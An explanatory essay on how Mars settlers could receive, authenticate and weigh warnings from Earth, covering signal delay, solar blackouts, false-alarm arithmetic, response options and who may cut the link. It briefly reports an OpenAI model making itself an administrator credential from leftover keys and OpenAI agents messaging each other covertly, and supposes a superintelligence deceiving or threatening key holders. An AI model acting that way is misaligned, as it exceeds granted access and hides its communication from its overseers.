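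Light delay matters more when people need to discuss a warning. Suppose Mars is 20 light-minutes away, and at noon engineers on Earth tell the settlers to stop using new software for the air plant. The message arrives at 12:20. The settlers ask which version, and even if someone on Earth replies at once, the answer won't arrive until 1:00. When Mars is farthest from Earth, a question and its answer take about 44 minutes.

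In this example, asking five questions one at a time would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, but asking them all in one message would take only 40 minutes. Engineers could save more time by sending their evidence with the warning and answering the obvious questions in advance. These methods work well for a faulty pump, but less well when the settlers suspect that the engineers are impostors, because they would want to react to each answer.

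About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and the charged gas around it disturbs radio signals that pass nearby. NASA (2026) describes this as a period when contact with its Mars missions is impossible. NASA stops sending commands so that spacecraft do not receive corrupted ones, according to Mars Daily's *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction*. The blackout usually lasts about two weeks, and the latest ran from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, as Scientific American reports.

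When the Sun is between Earth and Mars, a relay satellite could send messages around it. If the satellite shared Earth's orbit around the Sun but stayed a sixth of the way around from Earth, a signal would travel about 480 million kilometres instead of 380 million and take about 27 minutes instead of 21. The extra delay would be minor compared with the two-week communication gap it would prevent. Nobody has yet built such a relay for Mars.

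Links between planets would also be intermittent, so each relay would store a message until the next relay is in view, send it on, and delete its own copy only after confirming that the message has arrived. Routers on Earth's internet, by contrast, soon discard data they cannot pass on. Mars rovers already send most of their data in a similar way to the planetary relays, through orbiters that collect it as they pass overhead and later transmit it to Earth.

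An urgent warning could spend hours queued at relays unless they gave it priority. Settlers who wanted to cut contact with Earth would have to delete any harmful messages already stored in the satellites above them, as well as turn their antennas away.

### When nobody answers

If Earth went silent, the cause could be anything from a broken antenna to the end of civilisation. NASA faced a much smaller version of this problem with its Mars orbiter MAVEN. On 6 December 2025 the spacecraft was in excellent condition when it passed behind Mars for what should have been less than an hour, according to Ars Technica's *NASA's MAVEN spacecraft went out with a whisper* (2026). Controllers heard nothing when it was due back in contact. They listened for faint signals and sent commands in case it could still receive them. The Curiosity rover photographed the sky along MAVEN's expected path but did not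 find it.

The solar blackout then interrupted the search, which NASA resumed on 16 January (*NASA will try hailing its silent MAVEN Mars orbiter today*). NASA gave up in June, about six months after losing contact, and was still investigating the cause. If Earth went silent, settlers would have more evidence to examine, such as city lights and other transmitters, but they might have to decide how to respond within days.

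A regular "all is well" signal would make silence more informative. Suppose Earth sends one every hour, and one in a hundred fails to arrive for some harmless reason. If the settlers raise the alarm only after three signals in a row fail to arrive, they will have a false alarm about once in a million hours, or every 114 years. This assumes that the failures are independent, but one broken antenna could cause dozens in a row. Several stations with separate equipment and owners would make the signal much more reliable.

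The signal is useless if an enemy controls the sender. In 1942 German forces in the Netherlands captured Huub Lauwers, a radio operator working for British intelligence, and made him continue transmitting. He warned London by leaving out the security check that was supposed to show he was free. His superiors there did not believe the warning and went on parachuting agents into German hands for more than a year.

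Settlers could ask for a digital signature, which shows that a message's sender has a particular secret key, but not that the sender is honest, free or even human. According to Axios, one of OpenAI's models found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself a new administrator credential. Requiring signatures from several people in different countries, who keep their keys off networked computers, would be safer. But a superintelligence that had deceived or threatened all of them could still send messages with valid signatures.

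Settlers would have to authenticate bad news too. An attacker could cut a town off from its suppliers by sending a convincing false warning. The false tip to the Philadelphia police did no harm because it was marked as spam, but a settlement that got used to dismissing machine-written reports might dismiss a true one.

### How often an alarm would be right

An authentic warning can still be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster serious enough to justify isolation. People monitoring Earth would detect 90 percent of such disasters but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. Over 10,000 years, they would detect 90 of 100 disasters and raise 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 years. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, would be true.

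If *p* is the yearly chance of the disaster, *d* the chance of detecting it and *f* the chance of a false alarm in a year without one, then:

chance that an alarm is true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Monitoring system | Disasters missed | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 10% | 15% |
| 99% detection, 5% false alarms | 1% | 17% |
| 90% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 10% | 65% |
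| Two independent systems like the one in the top row, which must agree | 19% | 77% |

Better detection hardly makes an alarm more believable, because most alarms are false alarms from the far more numerous quiet years. Reducing false alarms or requiring a second source helps much more, though a town that waits for alarms from two systems will miss more disasters. For a rarer disaster, with a one in a thousand chance per year, fewer than 2 percent of the original system's alarms would be true.

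Whether 15 percent is enough to act on depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of isolation when the alarm is true, *C* the cost of isolation when it is false, and *P* the chance that it is true. On average, isolation gains *P* × *B* and loses (1 − *P*) × *C*. It therefore pays when:

*P* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If an alarm has a 15 percent chance of being true, isolation is worthwhile when *B* is more than about 5.5 times *C*. A self-sufficient town might lose only some trade and visitors by isolating itself, while everyone's life could be at stake if the alarm is true. If *B* is 100 times *C*, the town should act on any alarm with more than a 1 percent chance of being true.

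For a settlement that needs Earth's spare parts, a long isolation could be fatal, so *C* is very large. *B* is also smaller, because a settlement that isolates itself from a real danger may still die when its pumps fail. If *C* is ten times *B*, the settlement should isolate itself only if it is more than 91 percent sure that the warning is true. The first settlements will almost certainly depend on Earth, so they will often have good reason to ignore warnings that turn out to be true.

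Settlers can improve their position by starting with the least disruptive measures. Holding incoming messages for a day does very little harm, so a weak alarm is reason enough to do it. Turning away a season's cargo ships is much more serious. If false alarms came about every 20 years and a town isolated itself for 26 months after each one, it would spend roughly a tenth of its time needlessly isolated. Three years of stored spare parts would at least let it survive those periods. Stockpiles are therefore useful even when nothing has gone wrong on Earth, because they let settlers take a warning seriously.

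A false alarm in 1983 shows how someone might judge a warning without doing the arithmetic. On 26 September Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system signalled the launch of an American missile, and then four more. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

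Petrov later said that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. His threshold for reporting one should have been far above 50 percent, because retaliation could have killed hundreds of millions of people if the alarm was false and saved very few if it was true. Settlers would have months to find a second source for slow dangers, such as an infected ship, but a hostile program might give them even less time than the minutes Petrov had.

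### What each warning makes possible

The best response depends on the danger, and some responses need years of preparation.

| Danger | Response | How soon it could take effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on an approaching ship | refuse it entry to the town | at once | passengers need somewhere to live |
| Hostile software | cut data links and use manual controls | minutes | it may already be inside |
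| Radiation from a solar storm | take shelter underground | minutes | some people may be far away |
| Disaster in the settlement | send help from Earth | six months to about three years | launch windows |
| Asteroid | push it off course | years | a spacecraft has to be ready |

A ship already on its way to Mars cannot turn around if the settlers close their port. SpaceX plans for Starships to slow down in the Martian atmosphere and land directly, so a ship might not carry enough fuel to stay in orbit for months. Settlers could avoid having to choose between the passengers' lives and their own by building a second landing site far from town and stocking it with food, air and medicine.

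Cutting data links is quick but does not stop a program that has already arrived. Settlers would then have to run the air and water plants by hand while they searched their computers for it. They would need to practise this and keep instructions on paper. People on Earth are not well prepared for an AI emergency either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists an emergency response plan for companies and governments among about 400 open research questions.

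Physical help from Earth would rarely reach settlers on Mars in time. Settlers who asked for it at a random moment would wait about 13 months on average for the next launch window, and the flight would take months more. Advice would arrive much faster by radio. After an explosion aboard Apollo 13 in April 1970, engineers in Houston worked out how to make an air filter fit using items already in the spacecraft, and read the instructions to the crew. Engineers on Earth could do the same for settlers on Mars, with a longer delay, provided the settlers trusted the instructions. Settlers could also send advice to Earth, but they could not ship enough food to make a difference to billions of people.

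Deflecting an asteroid would remove the danger itself. In 2022 NASA's half-tonne DART spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres a second and changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres a second. The recoil from rock flying off the surface added to the push. In 2023 Andrew Cheng and colleagues estimated that this made the push about 3.6 times as strong as the spacecraft's impact alone. The true figure could have been between 2.2 and 4.9, mainly because nobody knew the asteroid's mass.

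ESA's Hera spacecraft has reached Dimorphos to study the effects of a spacecraft's impact on the asteroid. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reported the early results in November. The impact flattened one face of the asteroid and left a crater across its full width, but the rest of the surface looks much as it did before. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide are orbiting it and its larger companion (IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026)).

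These results suggest that deflection is feasible but more complicated than the change in orbit indicated. A crater that wide raises the possibility that a much harder impact would break a similar asteroid into several pieces, which would then have to be dealt with. Boulders could also endanger a second spacecraft sent to complete the deflection.

Hera was due to move to within about 13 kilometres in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will use radar to look inside an asteroid (ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026)). Researchers will study the pair for six months. Measuring the mass of Dimorphos should show how much of the push came from rock thrown off by the impact, according to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). Engineers need that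 figure to predict how other asteroids would respond to an impact.

The earlier the warning, the smaller the push needed to deflect an asteroid. Three impacts like DART's could make an asteroid the size of Dimorphos miss Earth with ten years' warning, but it would take about 26 with one year's warning. DART took NASA more than five years from the start of preliminary design to impact, so a spacecraft begun after a one-year warning would be far too late. Because Mars is about half as wide as Earth, an asteroid heading there would need about half the push, but settlers would need their own rockets or a promise from Earth to launch one for them.

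### Who may cut the link

The only people who know about a warning and understand it may have no authority to act on it. In May and again in June, OpenAI's staff saw agents sending each other messages in ways they were not supposed to. But in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not grasp what this meant, according to OpenAI's report.

Toyota dealt with a similar problem in its factories by letting any worker on the assembly line pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop production. A settlement could similarly let more people take the less disruptive measures. Anyone on watch could hold incoming data for a day, while only an elected council could extend the hold to a month. Turning away cargo ships might require a vote of the whole town, unless the ships were due before people could vote.

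These powers would be easy to abuse. A ruler could use a false alarm to stop settlers from hearing news from other worlds or calling for help. Each restriction would be safer if it expired automatically unless the council renewed it, and if several independent groups could examine the original warning. The settlers should also avoid leaving the decision to an AI from the company whose software they suspect.

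In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall says settlements that cut off communication would need an effective way to police the ban. One resident with a hidden receiver could let in a dangerous message, but searching every home for receivers would give the authorities great power over people who already depend on them for air.

Settlers might not have the legal right to cut contact. Under the Outer Space Treaty, countries keep jurisdiction over the spacecraft and bases they register and must supervise their companies' activities in space. A government on Earth could therefore order a Martian town to keep its data link open, even if the settlers had begun to wonder who was really controlling that government. SpaceX's 2020 terms of service for Starlink described Mars as "a free planet" over which no Earth-based government has authority, but a company cannot override a treaty through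 a customer contract. Governments and settlers would do better to agree on the right to isolate before anyone needs it.

### When the danger is on Mars

Warnings could also go from Mars to Earth. If settlers reported an outbreak or lost control of an AI system, people on Earth would have to decide whether to cut off Mars. They would lose very little by doing so. If they considered only their own interests, and cutting Mars off in a real emergency would prevent a loss a thousand times larger than the one it caused them, any alarm with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being true would justify it. They would then cut contact after nearly every false alarm, and settlers who needed spare parts could die as a result.

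Earth could reduce that harm by continuing to send cargo ships while refusing to let any ship return. A pathogen on Mars cannot reach people on Earth on a ship that never comes back. People on Earth could still listen to the settlers over a simple voice link not connected to other computers. If the danger was an AI, though, the cargo might help it build something, and people on Earth would have to weigh that risk against the settlers' lives.

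A settlement that expected to be abandoned would have a strong reason to hide bad news. On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that this was like punishing the country for being good at detecting new variants. The variant had already reached Europe, so the restrictions could not have kept it out. Martian officials who remembered that case might wait for more evidence before telling Earth about an unusual fever. Governments on Earth could make early reports more likely by guaranteeing in advance that they would keep sending food, medicine and spare parts.
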